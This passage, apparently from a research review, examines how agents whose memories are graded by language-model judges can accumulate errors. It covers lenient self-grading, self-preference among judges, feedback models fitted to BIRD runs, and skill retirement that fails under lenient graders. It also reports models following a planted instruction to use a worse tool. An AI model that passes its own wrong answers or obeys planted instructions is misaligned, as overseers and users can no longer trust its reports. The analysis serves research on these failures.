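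People's consumption can narrow even without a recommender. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, started from real Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening histories, then simulated two years of choices with monthly retraining. For each choice, the user followed the recommender with a fixed probability and otherwise chose alone. Individual users' consumption became more concentrated over time at every probability tested, including zero, so the recommender can't be the whole cause. In this simulation, users choosing alone often return to items they have bought before, which also creates a feedback loop.

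The recommender had a clearer effect on the market as a whole. Barlacchi and colleagues measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every product sells equally and approaches 1 when a few products take nearly all the sales. With one algorithm on the Amazon data, the coefficient was 0.71 when users ignored the recommendations and 0.95 when they always followed them. On the music data, the differences were small. In both datasets, the rise in concentration slowed over time, so concentration seemed to approach a limit.

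In these two simulations, the recommender changes what people choose but not what they like. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) lets tastes change too. In its model, a user's interest in an item rises after a click and falls when the user sees the item without clicking. It calls the process degenerate if interest eventually moves arbitrarily far from its starting point. In the weak form, interest may come back at times, while in the strong form it never returns.

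For weak degeneracy, it is enough that the system keeps showing the item and that interest always has some chance of moving further up when it is above a certain level, and further down when it is below. Strong degeneracy follows if, in addition, single steps have a maximum size and extreme interests keep moving outward by at least a fixed amount on average. A simpler version without randomness has the rule

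next interest = (1 + *k*) × current interest + *b*.

If *k* is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −*b*/*k*. If *k* is above 0, any departure from that level grows exponentially.

Jiang and colleagues then simulated a recommender that showed five of 100 items at a time. Under every method except random selection, the user's top interests and the recommendations quickly narrowed to the same five items. A system with exact knowledge of the user's current interests caused faster drift than two standard algorithms that had to learn those interests by experiment. Better predictions therefore don't prevent this kind of loop, and can speed it up. Because the user's own reactions drive the process here, even random selection led to drift, though much more slowly.

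### When retraining settles

Whether a loop settles or runs away is a central question in the theory of performative prediction, which studies models that change the data they later learn from. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges a high interest rate because of it, and so makes default more likely. They write *D*(θ) for the data that appear after the bank deploys a model with parameters θ. Retraining picks the model that fits those data best:

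θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes the average loss ℓ(*z*; θ) on data *z* from *D*(θₜ).

Their main result is that retraining settles when the data respond weakly enough to the model. In symbols, the condition is

ε < γ/β.

Here ε limits how far the data can shift when the model changes. The distance between *D*(θ) and *D*(θ′) is at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, which determines how clearly the data determine a single best model. β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the model or the data change. Each retraining multiplies the distance between two possible models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, repeated retraining leads to the same stable model from every starting point.

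One of their examples is a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. The coin has a natural bias μ, but once someone predicts a bias of θ, the actual bias becomes μ + εθ. Retraining sets the next prediction to the bias just observed. With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, starting from a prediction of zero, the predictions are 0.1, 0.13 and 0.139, and they settle at 0.1/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.143. The feedback makes the final bias 43% larger than the natural one. A biased judge in a weak feedback loop could behave the same way, with a final error somewhat larger than the one-time error but without the bias coming to dominate.

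But a system can settle on a bad result. The store in the 1.1 model also settles, at 100% agent queries. By then the analysts could write queries that are 5% better and their share would still shrink, because their weight of 1.05 would be lower than the agent's 1.1. This is entrenchment, in which favored items hold their place even when better ones are available. Perdomo and colleagues make a related distinction between a stable model, which best fits the data it produces, and an optimal one, which has the lowest loss once its effect on the data is included. The two are close when the loss is well behaved and the data respond only weakly to the model.

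When the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In another of their examples, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 if it is lower, so the retrained model alternates between 0 and 1 forever. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) avoid this by choosing at random among the models from successive rounds. They prove that such a mixture becomes stable however the data change in response to the models, provided the learning method has "no regret," meaning that its average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. But "stable" still refers to data that the models helped produce, so if those data are a judge's verdicts, the mixture can agree with the judge and be wrong.

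These theorems don't directly cover a language model's memory. When an agent reads only the four most similar episodes, a tiny change in similarity can replace one episode with another, so the agent's next query may change abruptly. The loss of a large neural network also doesn't generally have the required curvature. The condition is more useful as a guide to what to measure, which is how much the next round's items change when the current ones do.

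### When users can't reject an item

A recommender's users can ignore a bad suggestion, but in a self-judged memory the same model writes the item and gives the feedback, so a mistake it can't detect gets no negative feedback. *EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) describes an experiment that comes close to this situation, using three recommender systems with language models inside. In one the model invented extra user choices as training data, in another it wrote profiles of users and items, and in the third it recommended items directly. The researchers used real records of films, books and local businesses, divided the later part of each record into five periods, and retrained the systems after each period.

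By default, the experiment recorded every recommendation as something the user had consumed. This assumes that exposure creates more of the same, and it gives users no way to decline a recommendation. Park and colleagues call it a stress test, not a realistic deployment. Recommendations generally became more concentrated on popular items between the first period and the last. The system that recommended films directly also got worse at predicting what people had actually watched, and its recall (the share of those films that it recommended) fell by up to 6.2%.

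Several other problems persisted without growing much. The profile writer gave more than 93% of the film users a wrong occupation in every period, and the share of men in its profiles rose only from 85.9% to 86.8%. Park and colleagues also found that users separated into two groups in the direct recommender's internal representation, and the distance between the groups grew from 3.73 to 9.29. However, they defined the groups by users' positions in the last period and then traced them backward, which would tend to make earlier distances look smaller. This procedure can't explain all of the separation, since a conventional recommender without a language model showed much weaker separation or none.

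When researchers replaced half of the recorded recommendations with items that people had actually chosen, the direct recommender's recall on films rose by 23.7% over the five periods. Part of this gain may come from having more recent human data. With no human choices added, the item in a user's history that received the most attention from the model was one of its own earlier recommendations for 86–92% of users. With half the choices human, this share was 45–65%. The model may just pay most attention to recent items, whoever chose them, but its past recommendations had still become the main evidence for its new ones.

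Simulated users still can't fully refuse recommendations when language models play them. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) had models play up to 20,000 shoppers over 15 rounds with retraining. The shoppers had profiles based on real purchase histories, but each had to pick one item from every list, so they could choose among the recommendations but not decline them all. Recommenders that generate item codes narrowed what the shoppers saw less than traditional ones did, but still showed signs of narrowing.

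Of this research's findings, the effect of selection on evidence carries over best to a judged store. If a system never retrieves an item, whether a song or a database query, it collects no evidence of how useful that item is. The contrast between single and repeated training also carries over, because it depends on reusing the system's own results, not on anything specific to shopping. Chaney and colleagues also warn that data collected under one recommender make similar recommenders look better. A developer who tests a new judge against the old judge's verdicts risks the same mistake.

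The results on changing tastes carry over poorly to language models. Repeated exposure may make someone like a song more, but a count of orders doesn't become a count of customers through repeated use. A judge with fixed weights also keeps the same preferences between rounds, although the examples in its prompt can change its verdicts. The measured rates of narrowing don't show how fast errors accumulate in an agent's memory, because Chaney and colleagues measured similarity between people and Barlacchi and colleagues measured the concentration of sales. A memory can also contain many copies of the same *correct* method, which is often what its designer wants.

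The missing veto could make a self-judged store worse than a recommender, but it doesn't have to. Users' clicks reflect what they like, while a judge's scores may be meant to reflect correctness, and the judge can reject some errors that users wouldn't notice. The outcome depends on whether the feedback can reveal that a favored item is wrong. A shopper can return the wrong book, but a manager given a believable but wrong customer count may have nothing to compare it with.

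### When a model shapes the people who correct it

Human feedback isn't fully independent if the people giving it have learned from the model. An analyst at the shop who has seen the March query many times may approve the April one because it looks familiar. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) study cases where a language model learns from its users' beliefs while they learn from its answers.

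In their mathematical model, one AI system and *N* − 1 people all try to estimate the same number. Each person keeps making unbiased but noisy measurements. The AI system combines everyone's estimates and reports the result, which the people then use to update their own estimates. Each person mistakenly treats this report as new evidence, although it already contains that person's earlier estimate, and so counts the same evidence repeatedly.

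Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI system gives to each person's estimate, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI system's report. The group is certain to settle on a wrong value if

(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

Below this threshold, the estimates approach the truth. The left side is how much of one unit of confidence comes back after one trip around the loop. The AI system passes a fraction λ₂ of it to each of *N* − 1 people, and each returns a fraction λ₁. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 in both directions are enough to cross the threshold. But people may give less weight to a report that represents a larger group, so the threshold doesn't necessarily get easier to reach as *N* grows.

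The theorem doesn't establish how far the final value is from the truth. Above the threshold, repeated counting gives the earliest measurements most of the weight, so the group can end up close to the truth if those measurements happened to be accurate. The participants also start out unbiased, so double counting can make an early random error permanent even without the judge's bias in the first premise above.

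Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, held opinions on questions from an online debate forum. Another copy summarized all their opinions, and the 100 copies received the summary as an expert view. On all four topics, the opinions ended up near one extreme of the scale. On one topic, the opinions initially averaged near the middle and moved to about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Simple averaging would have left them near the middle, so the model itself must have pushed them toward the extreme. But the copies received no new outside evidence, and they are likely to react more alike than 100 people would.

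The evidence from real use is less clear. Qiu and colleagues examined WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT models gathered through a third-party website over about a year. They measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. On these subjects, variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5-turbo users.

The researchers found better support for the hypothesis around the dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. At all three switches they could test, the trend in variety on these subjects turned downward. When they followed the most active users individually, all six effects were in the same direction, but only two were statistically significant. A gradual change in the site's audience wouldn't normally cause a sudden turn on those dates. But a new version that had learned nothing from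 its users could still cause one if it was better at certain tasks and people began to use it mainly for those.

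## How inflated grades change what an agent retrieves and trusts

The results of the feedback models above depend heavily on how strongly one round's items shape the next. Asadolahi and colleagues tried to measure this for a working agent, using the BIRD runs. They also worked out how an inflated grade can give a wrong entry more influence than an honest grade would.

### The Echo Gap

Their definitions start from two numbers for each entry *i* in a memory. The grade *r*ᵢ is what a model gives the entry when the agent saves it. The true value *U*ᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The bias is the difference:

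*b*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − *U*ᵢ.

The shop's wrong March query has a true value of 0 but got a passing grade of 1, so its bias is 1. If the judge failed a correct query, that query's bias would be −1.

Asadolahi and colleagues use the name Echo Gap for a memory that meets two conditions, both of which concern only its wrong entries:

- The grades overrate them on average: E[*b* | *U* = 0] > 0.
- The agent reuses the most overrated ones most: Cov(*b*, *n* | *U* = 0) > 0. Here *n* is the number of times the agent has reused an entry, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together.

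Almost any graded memory meets the overrating condition. A wrong entry has a true value of 0, so if grades are 0 or 1, its bias equals its grade and can't be negative. The average bias of wrong entries is then the judge's leniency, meaning the share of wrong answers it passes. A judge that passes even one wrong answer in a thousand meets the condition, however accurately it grades right answers.

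The reuse condition is meant to exclude inflated scores that affect nothing. A memory that ranks by score meets it almost by design, because a wrong entry's bias equals its score and the system retrieves high-scoring entries more often. The BIRD agent is a harder case because it ignores scores during retrieval. Asadolahi and colleagues therefore widen "reuse" to include how much the planner relies on an entry after seeing it. That is reasonable, but reliance is much harder to measure than the number of retrievals.

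To measure leniency outside BIRD, three models answered factual questions and graded their own answers without a reference. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 31% of its own wrong answers (95% confidence interval 26 to 35%), GPT-5.4-mini 54% (49 to 58%) and GPT-5.4 41% (36 to 47%). These figures can't be used to rank the models, because the procedure for deciding which answers were right was not the same for all three. The figures may also not be very stable. In a pooled memory of 300 Haiku answers from elsewhere in the study, 144 had a passing grade, but only 15 of those were right. At most 285 of the 300 answers were therefore wrong, and the 129 that passed imply a leniency of at least 45%, compared with the 31% measured here.

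The share of passing entries that are wrong also depends heavily on how difficult the questions are. In that pooled memory, about 90% of passing entries were wrong. On BIRD, the grader was far more lenient, at 76%, but only 42% of passing entries were wrong, because the agent answered more than half of the questions correctly.

### Ranking by score and trusting a displayed score

Asadolahi and colleagues write the influence of an entry as a product,

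influence = π(*i*) × τ(*Q*ᵢ),

where π(*i*) is the probability that the system retrieves the entry and τ(*Q*ᵢ) is the weight that the planner gives to an entry with stored score *Q*ᵢ. They compare two memories with the same *W* wrong entries and *R* right ones. In the honest memory, wrong entries score 0 and right ones score 1. In the inflated memory, wrong entries score *b*, somewhere between 0 and 1, and right ones still score 1.

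Take ranking first, and suppose the planner trusts every retrieved entry equally. The system retrieves each entry with a probability proportional to e^(*Q*/*T*). The constant *T* controls how much the scores matter: when it is close to 0, the system retrieves almost nothing but the top-scoring entries. The wrong entries' share of retrievals is then

- honest memory: *W* / (*W* + *R*e^(1/*T*))
- inflated memory: *W*e^(*b*/*T*) / (*W*e^(*b*/*T*) + *R*e^(1/*T*)).

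Dividing the inflated share by the honest one gives the amplification,

*A* = e^(*b*/*T*) × (*W* + *R*e^(1/*T*)) / (*W*e^(*b*/*T*) + *R*e^(1/*T*)).

The fraction after the multiplication sign is at most 1, because inflation only adds to its denominator. So *A* can't exceed e^(*b*/*T*), and it comes close to that bound when wrong entries are rare.

With 20 wrong entries, 80 right ones, *T* = 0.5 and the maximum bias of 1, wrong entries make up 3.3% of retrievals from the honest memory and 20% from the inflated one. The amplification is 6.1, below the bound of 7.4.

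The sixfold increase ends at 20%, which is exactly the wrong entries' share of the memory. When *b* is 1, every entry has the same score, so ranking by score is the same as picking at random. As long as right entries keep their score of 1, inflation can make the scores useless, but it can't make ranking by score worse than ignoring the scores.

For that to happen, wrong entries would have to outscore right ones. There is weak evidence of this from a memory of 50 answers to SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. A right answer outscored a wrong one only 41% of the time, where chance would give 50%, but the memory seems to have held only four right answers.

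Trust works differently. If the system retrieves by similarity alone, the two memories produce the same retrievals, π cancels, and

*A* = τ(*b*) / τ(0).

Suppose the shop's planner copies 60% of the precedents marked correct and 20% of those marked wrong. Wrongly marking the March query correct then triples its chance of being copied when it is retrieved, even if it is retrieved no more often. If the system also ranks precedents by the score it displays, the query is retrieved more often too, and the two increases multiply.

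The algebra for trust only restates the assumption that the planner relies more on entries with higher scores. Experiments are needed to test whether planners do this, and how much. Both factors compare two fixed memories, so they describe a larger one-time effect rather than one that grows over time. The effect compounds only if the mistakes that the planner copies enter the memory and pass the judge again.

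### The write-back model with the BIRD numbers

Asadolahi and colleagues model this step with four quantities. Let *p* be the share of wrong entries among those with a passing grade. The agent's error rate on new questions is

*e*(*p*) = *e*₀ + κ*p*, up to a maximum of 1,

where *e*₀ is the error rate with a clean memory and κ, the coupling, is how much the error rate rises as the memory goes from clean to entirely wrong. The judge passes wrong answers with probability ℓ (its leniency) and right ones with probability *s* (its sensitivity). The wrong share of the new passing entries is then

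*q*(*p*) = *e*(*p*)ℓ / [*e*(*p*)ℓ + (1 − *e*(*p*))*s*].

The memory settles when new entries have the same wrong share as old ones, so that *p* = *q*(*p*). Multiplying out gives a quadratic,

κ(ℓ − *s*)*p*² + (*e*₀(ℓ − *s*) + *s* − κℓ)*p* − *e*₀ℓ = 0.

(This is the version in the appendix of the paper. The main text lacks the minus sign before κℓ, which the algebra requires.)

On BIRD, the leniency was 0.76 and the sensitivity 0.90. The other two values were estimated by counting how many of the four episodes the planner read before each question were wrong but had a passing grade. The agent erred 32% of the time when none were and 61% of the time when all four were. A straight line through all the data has a slope of 0.38, so *e*₀ = 0.32 and κ = 0.38.

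Starting from a clean memory, and letting each round's entries replace the last, the model gives:

| Round | Wrong share of the memory | Agent's error rate | Wrong share of new passing entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Settled | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.45 |

Lenient grading alone produces the 0.28 in the first round. Feedback raises it to 0.45, or 1.6 times as much. The BIRD agent deletes nothing, so it would reach the same level more slowly. Close to that level, replacing the whole memory each round removes about 62% of the remaining gap per round, while a memory that keeps everything has to double in size to remove about 35%.

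According to the theorem, a coupling above some critical value makes this settled state unstable and drives the memory to *p* = 1, where every passing entry is wrong. With the BIRD values, the memory can't stay at *p* = 1. The agent would still answer 30% of questions correctly there, and the judge would pass most of those answers. Only 66% of the new passing entries would then be wrong, so the memory would start to recover.

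Full corruption is self-sustaining only if *e*₀ + κ is at least 1, meaning that an agent with an entirely wrong memory never answers correctly. With *e*₀ at 0.32, κ would have to reach 0.68. Below that limit, the curve *q*(*p*) starts above the line *q* = *p*, ends below it and bends in only one direction, so it crosses the line exactly once, at a settled state that is always stable. Stronger coupling moves this state upward, to 0.56 when κ is 0.5 and to 0.72 when κ is 0.6. In this model, an agent that can still sometimes answer correctly whatever it reads will therefore not settle into an entirely wrong memory, though its error rate can still be high.

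### Whether the BIRD runs show feedback

The observed wrong share was 0.42. Asadolahi and colleagues take this as support for the feedback model, because it is close to 0.45 and far from 0.28. There are several reasons to doubt this interpretation.

They also ran the same agent without memory, and it got 47.6% of the questions wrong, slightly more than the agent with self-graded memory. If the judge had graded those answers with the same leniency and sensitivity, 43% of the passing ones would have been wrong. That figure involves no feedback, and it is closer to 0.42 than the model's prediction is. The 0.28 comes from the 32% error rate on questions where the retrieved episodes were clean. It is the right baseline only if the clean episodes are why the agent did so well on those questions.

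Wrong precedents may predict a wrong answer without causing it. Suppose one of the shop's databases has a confusing column that records both refunds and sales. The agent will get many questions about that column wrong, whether or not it reads its earlier attempts. Because those questions resemble one another, each will also retrieve wrong precedents. Asadolahi and colleagues checked for this by dividing the questions into three difficulty levels, and the slope stayed between 0.32 and 0.40 in each. But three levels are coarse, and the confusing column could affect easy and hard questions alike.

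Another check points to the same problem. They recalculated which episodes the system would have retrieved at other settings, without rerunning the agent. The slope was 0.38 for the nearest four episodes and 0.44 for the nearest eight, although the planner had read only four. If only the episodes it read mattered, including four more that it never saw should barely change the slope. The difference is small, but it fits the idea that wrong neighbors are partly a sign of areas where the agent is already weak.

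The prediction also isn't very independent of the result. A fitted line passes through the averages of its own data, so *e*₀ and κ together nearly reproduce the agent's average error rate, and applying the judge's two rates to it gives roughly the observed 0.42. The prediction would therefore come close whatever caused the slope. The small gap between 0.45 and 0.42 can be explained by a difference in definitions. The slope describes the share of *all* retrieved episodes that were wrong and passing, while *p* is a share of passing entries only. When both use the same definition, the model gives 0.41.

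However, the wrong share reportedly rose during the run before leveling off, which a constant error rate wouldn't produce. The best causal evidence comes from an experiment that changed only the stored grades. When the researchers lowered the grades of entries that failed automatic checks, the agent's accuracy rose by about 3 points, so the displayed grades do seem to affect the planner. But the experiment doesn't show that κ is 0.38 or that errors built up over the rounds.

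### How far current models trust a stored lesson

A cleaner test of trust would change the agent's memory but keep its evidence about the task the same. Nakayashiki ran such a test in October on eleven recent models (*Lessons from Luck*, 2026). It used 256 invented worlds, each with a recurring job that either of two tools could do. The better tool had worked in 80 to 93% of past runs and the worse one in 50 to 70%. In a scripted previous run, an agent used one of the tools and succeeded or failed by chance.

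A model then wrote a lesson from that run, following ReasoningBank's instructions, which differ for successful and failed runs. A new session of the same model received the full record of both tools, the result of the previous run and one memory item, and chose a tool for the next run.

When the better tool had failed by chance, the models chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases after reading the lesson from that failure, compared with 0.4% after reading an irrelevant note. The failure lesson did almost no harm when the previous run had succeeded (0.2%), so the effect depended on both the lesson and the reported failure. It was also larger when the models weren't told that failures were independent of one another, in which case an agent might reasonably suspect that the tool had broken.

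An inflated grade corresponds to the opposite case, in which the *worse* tool succeeds by luck and the agent records a success. In that case the lesson made almost no difference. The models chose the worse tool 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% of the time with the irrelevant note. This is fairly good news about the trust route, but the models were also given the tools' full record, which showed that the lesson was wrong. The shop's planner has no such record to check the March query against.

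The models also differed widely. After the chance failure, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool in 39% of cases, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. Nakayashiki also planted an unexplained instruction to use the worse tool. Four models followed it often, and the other seven almost always ignored it. Two of those seven, Grok 4.7 and Kimi K3, still followed the mistaken lessons in about a tenth of cases. The trust function τ therefore probably varies between models, and a value measured on one may be useless for another. The experiment covers one lesson that a model reads once, so it can't show whether such choices accumulate.

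### A biased judge and the next agent

Liu (2026), in *Memory Contagion*, tested whether a judge's bias can affect an agent that the judge never evaluates. An agent wrote four answers to each of several open-ended questions, and a judge with an artificial bias toward long answers picked one answer to each question to store in memory. An unbiased judge filled a second memory in the same way. Another agent then answered new questions using one memory or the other, and Liu measured how much the two sets of results differed.

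For an older model, DeepSeek V4-Chat, the distance was 13.18 (95% confidence interval 9.05 to 21.10) when the memory kept the answers intact. The distance fell to 2.03 when a language model merged and summarized the answers first, presumably because summaries are short whatever they summarize. For two newer models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the distance was 0.00, though the Claude result comes from a single run.

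Liu also tried a judge that preferred answers with phrases like "studies show." This preference did not spread in any of 15 controlled runs. The distance of 11.45 given for it in the paper's abstract comes from one exploratory run that later runs did not reproduce.

Even the positive result is hard to interpret. The biased judge's picks averaged 298 words and the unbiased judge's 290, so there was very little bias for the memory to pass on. The unit of the reported distance is also unclear, because Liu describes it as a comparison of judges' scores on a scale from 0 to 1, where a value of 13 is impossible. If the unit is words, later answers differed by more than the stored ones did, which could be amplification or noise in a test with six questions.

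The exact zeros are also odd, since two different memories would normally produce at least slightly different answers. The newer models may have ignored the length of the examples, as Liu suggests. Or the two judges may have picked the same answers, in which case the memories never differed. This is plausible because all the candidate answers scored about the same in some of the runs on authority. Nothing the later agent wrote went back into the memory, so the study tests a single transfer rather than a loop.

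Memory can also become biased when no judge is involved. *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents over 100 turns in which simulated users included social stereotypes in up to 30% of their messages. Every 20 turns, the agent scored people who differed only in traits such as age or religion. With DeepSeek-V3.1 and one memory product, the spread in scores between groups grew by 5.65 points on a 100-point scale in 80 turns, but it hardly grew with GPT-5-mini or Gemini 3 Flash.

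The users kept sending new stereotypes throughout, so a steady rise doesn't show that the bias fed on itself. But loops can occur without a judge. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that false records can take over a memory even without scores, because the agent copies them.

### Leniency toward one's own errors is not yet self-preference

Neither Haiku's 31% leniency nor the BIRD grader's 76% shows self-preference without a comparison with another model's equally wrong answers. Judges from another company tended to err in the same direction on Haiku's memory, so some of the wrong answers there probably just look right to many models.

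Outside memory research, *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared how models judge their own errors with how they judge those of other models. Six small open-weight models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged the wrong answers of all six without being told which model had written them. Even after adjustment for each judge's general leniency and for how easy each model's errors were to miss, all six judges were more likely to accept their own errors, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. If a judge accepts half of other models' wrong answers, those ratios mean that it accepts 70 to 90% of its own.

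This self-preference probably comes from the models making the same mistake twice rather than from favoring the author. When they answered the same questions again without seeing the earlier wrong answer, they repeated it or gave a compatible one in 79% of cases.

Jin and colleagues also fed the verdicts back to the models for five rounds. By the end, 67 to 96% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and had the judge's approval, while at most 6% had become right. The total number of false approvals also rose, but that isn't evidence of compounding because a running total can't fall. The loop also ran within one exchange and saved nothing for later tasks.

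The evidence for text is similar but messier. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 21 models check answers on nine benchmarks of math, logic and knowledge. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves or their own model family, and slightly fewer from other families.

Lu and colleagues measure a judge's usefulness by its verifier gain, the share of right answers among those it passes minus the share among all answers. Storing only the answers that pass would raise the share of right answers in a memory by the same amount. Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers. By this measure, the BIRD judge's gain was about 4 points, because 58% of the queries it passed were right, compared with 54% of all the agent's queries.

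As with GPT-5's programming results, part of this pattern may arise because a strong model's remaining errors are hard to spot. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which uses difficult mathematics problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were both worst at catching errors in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's trouble with its own errors isn't necessarily self-preference.

No published experiment seems to have had one model grade or rank a shared memory with entries by several authors, and then followed what the agents retrieved. To see how much self-preference could matter there, suppose the shop runs two agents, each of which has written 100 queries, 54 right and 46 wrong. One of the agents grades all 200. It passes 90% of the right queries whoever wrote them, but it passes 76% of its own wrong queries and only 50% of its colleague's. (The odds ratio is about 3.2, within the range for the medical images.)

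About 84 of the judge's own queries would pass, compared with 72 of the other agent's. In a system that retrieves only passing queries, this gives the judge's queries a weight of about 1.17, more than the 1.1 that led to a takeover in the simple model of compounding. The judge's passing queries would also be less reliable, with 58% correct compared with 68% of the other agent's, but the planner would see the same passing grade on all of them.

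To find out whether such an advantage compounds, researchers would have to let both agents keep writing and compare the resulting memory with a copy in which the planner and retrieval system never receive the same judge's grades.

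## Memories that the model itself deletes, copies and rewrites

That comparison copy matters because a memory can fill up with an agent's own habits even when nobody grades anything. Besides adding entries, agents delete old ones, copy earlier answers into new ones, and rewrite what they have stored. A biased judge can do a lot of damage through deletion, but copying and rewriting can entrench bad entries even without a biased judge.

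### Deleting skills that fail

Some skills that an agent such as Hermes writes for itself will contain bad advice. The agent can record whether it succeeds each time it uses a skill, then retire the skills that fail too often.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Ratchet*, give an exact rule for this. For each skill, the system computes

contribution = (successes − failures) / trials,

and retires the skill once it has at least 100 trials and a contribution of −0.10 or lower. That means a success rate of 45% or less. The coding agent whose self-written advice raised its success rate by about 33 points used this rule. A program tested its code, so the counts were accurate. On tasks without such tests, a judge has to decide what counts as a success.

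In *The Blind Curator*, the same group (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) examined how a faulty judge affects this kind of retirement. They took a grader that always gives the same verdict on the same work and corrupted its verdicts by controlled amounts, using a report-writing task for the main experiment and a coding task as a check. When they flipped passes and failures at equal rates, the agent kept retiring bad skills. When they turned failures into passes, retirement stopped working beyond a sharp threshold, and no amount of further data could restore it.

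A simple cutoff of 50% shows why. Suppose a skill truly succeeds with probability *p*, and the judge passes every real success but also a fraction ℓ of the failures. Then

apparent success rate = *p* + ℓ(1 − *p*).

If the skill works 20% of the time and the judge passes 40% of failures, the apparent success rate is 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 52%, and the agent keeps it. More trials make the agent more likely to keep the skill, because the measured rate settles closer to 52%. If the agent checks the skill only once, its chance of retiring it by luck is about 38% after 100 trials, about 11% after 1,000, and practically zero after 10,000.

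If the judge instead reverses 40% of all verdicts at random, the same skill appears to succeed 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 44% of the time, so the agent still retires it. Random flips pull every skill's measured success rate toward 50%, but they can't raise a bad skill's rate above 50% unless the judge is wrong more than half the time.

With the 45% cutoff from *Ratchet*, the highest true success rate at which a skill still gets retired in the long run is (0.45 − ℓ)/(1 − ℓ). The last three rows below use the leniency that Asadolahi and colleagues measured when models graded their own answers to factual questions:

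| Share of failures that the judge passes | Skills that the rule still retires |
|---|---|
| 0 | those that work 45% of the time or less |
| 10% | 39% or less |
| 31% (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 20% or less |
| 41% (GPT-5.4) | 7% or less |
| 54% (GPT-5.4-mini) | none |

Leniency probably differs between factual questions and whole tasks, so these rows are only a rough guide. But with the lenient BIRD grader, a skill that never worked would have appeared to work 76% of the time, far above the cutoff. Other cutoffs can be even more fragile. *SkillMentor* (2026) describes a system that deletes a skill when its success rate falls below 5%. If a judge supplied the counts, passing just 6% of failures would be enough to keep a useless skill.

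Random noise can also keep a bad skill above the 45% cutoff. A skill that works 40% of the time should be deleted, but it appears to work 46% of the time if the judge flips 30% of its verdicts at random. If the judge's only error is passing failures, it reaches the same 46% by passing just 10% of them.

Noise does more harm when an agent has to choose between nearly equal options. Ren (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, used six models to test seven methods by which agents revise their own prompts, skills and memories. Some proposed revisions were helpful, but selection by noisy scores was no better than chance at telling them from harmful ones, and errors accumulated over the rounds. This is consistent with the retirement result, because retirement averages at least 100 uses and looks for skills that fail badly. If one skill works 63% of the time and another 60%, comparing them over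 100 trials each picks the better one only about two thirds of the time. Unbiased noise alone can therefore let bad entries in, even where it doesn't stop the agent from removing the worst ones later.

### When disabled retirement lowers quality

In *The Blind Curator*, retirement failed in both kinds of task and across different failure rates, except with graders that passed almost no failures. The quality of the agent's work fell only when the false passes also cut off the supply of new skills, and otherwise held steady.

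The design of *Ratchet* suggests how a judge that passes failures could keep an agent from writing new skills. The agent writes a skill only after at least three recent failures show the same pattern, and failures that the judge passes don't count. Suppose four failures share a pattern. If the judge passes each one with probability 40%, independently, the chance that at least three still count is 48%. If the probability is 76%, the chance is about 5%. Independence is a doubtful assumption, since a judge that can't recognize one kind of mistake may miss all four.

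Steady quality also makes the fault hard to notice. Skills may keep leaving the library even after retirement has stopped, because a full library drops its lowest-scoring skill to make room for a new one. Zhang and colleagues had to count these removals separately to see that retirement had failed. They recommend a test before deployment that takes little effort: the operator plants known defects in some work and counts how many the judge passes.

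Their corrupted verdicts simulate leniency rather than self-preference. Self-preference would matter if one judge graded work by several authors. Suppose each of the shop's two agents keeps its own skills, and one agent's model grades the work of both. It passes 41% of its own failures and 10% of the other agent's. One of its own skills that works 10% of the time would then appear to work 47% of the time, while one of the other agent's that works 30% of the time would appear to work 37% of the time. Because of the judge's bias, the less useful skill would be kept and the more useful one deleted.

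### Bad deletions with a good judge

Even with a perfect judge, the rule can delete helpful skills and keep harmful ones, because the contribution score doesn't compare the agent's results with what it could do without the skill. The coding agent solved about 26% of its test problems before it had any skills. A skill that raised this to 40% would have a contribution of −0.20, so the rule would retire it. On easy tasks that the agent solves 90% of the time, a skill that lowered its success rate to 60% would score +0.20, so the rule would keep it.

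This also weakens a theorem in *Ratchet* that the library can lower the agent's expected success rate by at most a fixed margin from its level without skills. The proof assumes that the score is an unbiased estimate of the difference between having the skill and having none, but the formula doesn't measure that difference.

The same problem may help explain why one variant failed. When Zhang and colleagues let the system retire skills after only 20 trials and raised the cutoff to 50%, just two active skills remained after 100 rounds, and the agent did slightly worse than at the start. They blame unlucky results in small samples. But a 50% cutoff is also high when an agent without skills solves only a quarter of the problems, so the rule may have removed many skills that were helping.

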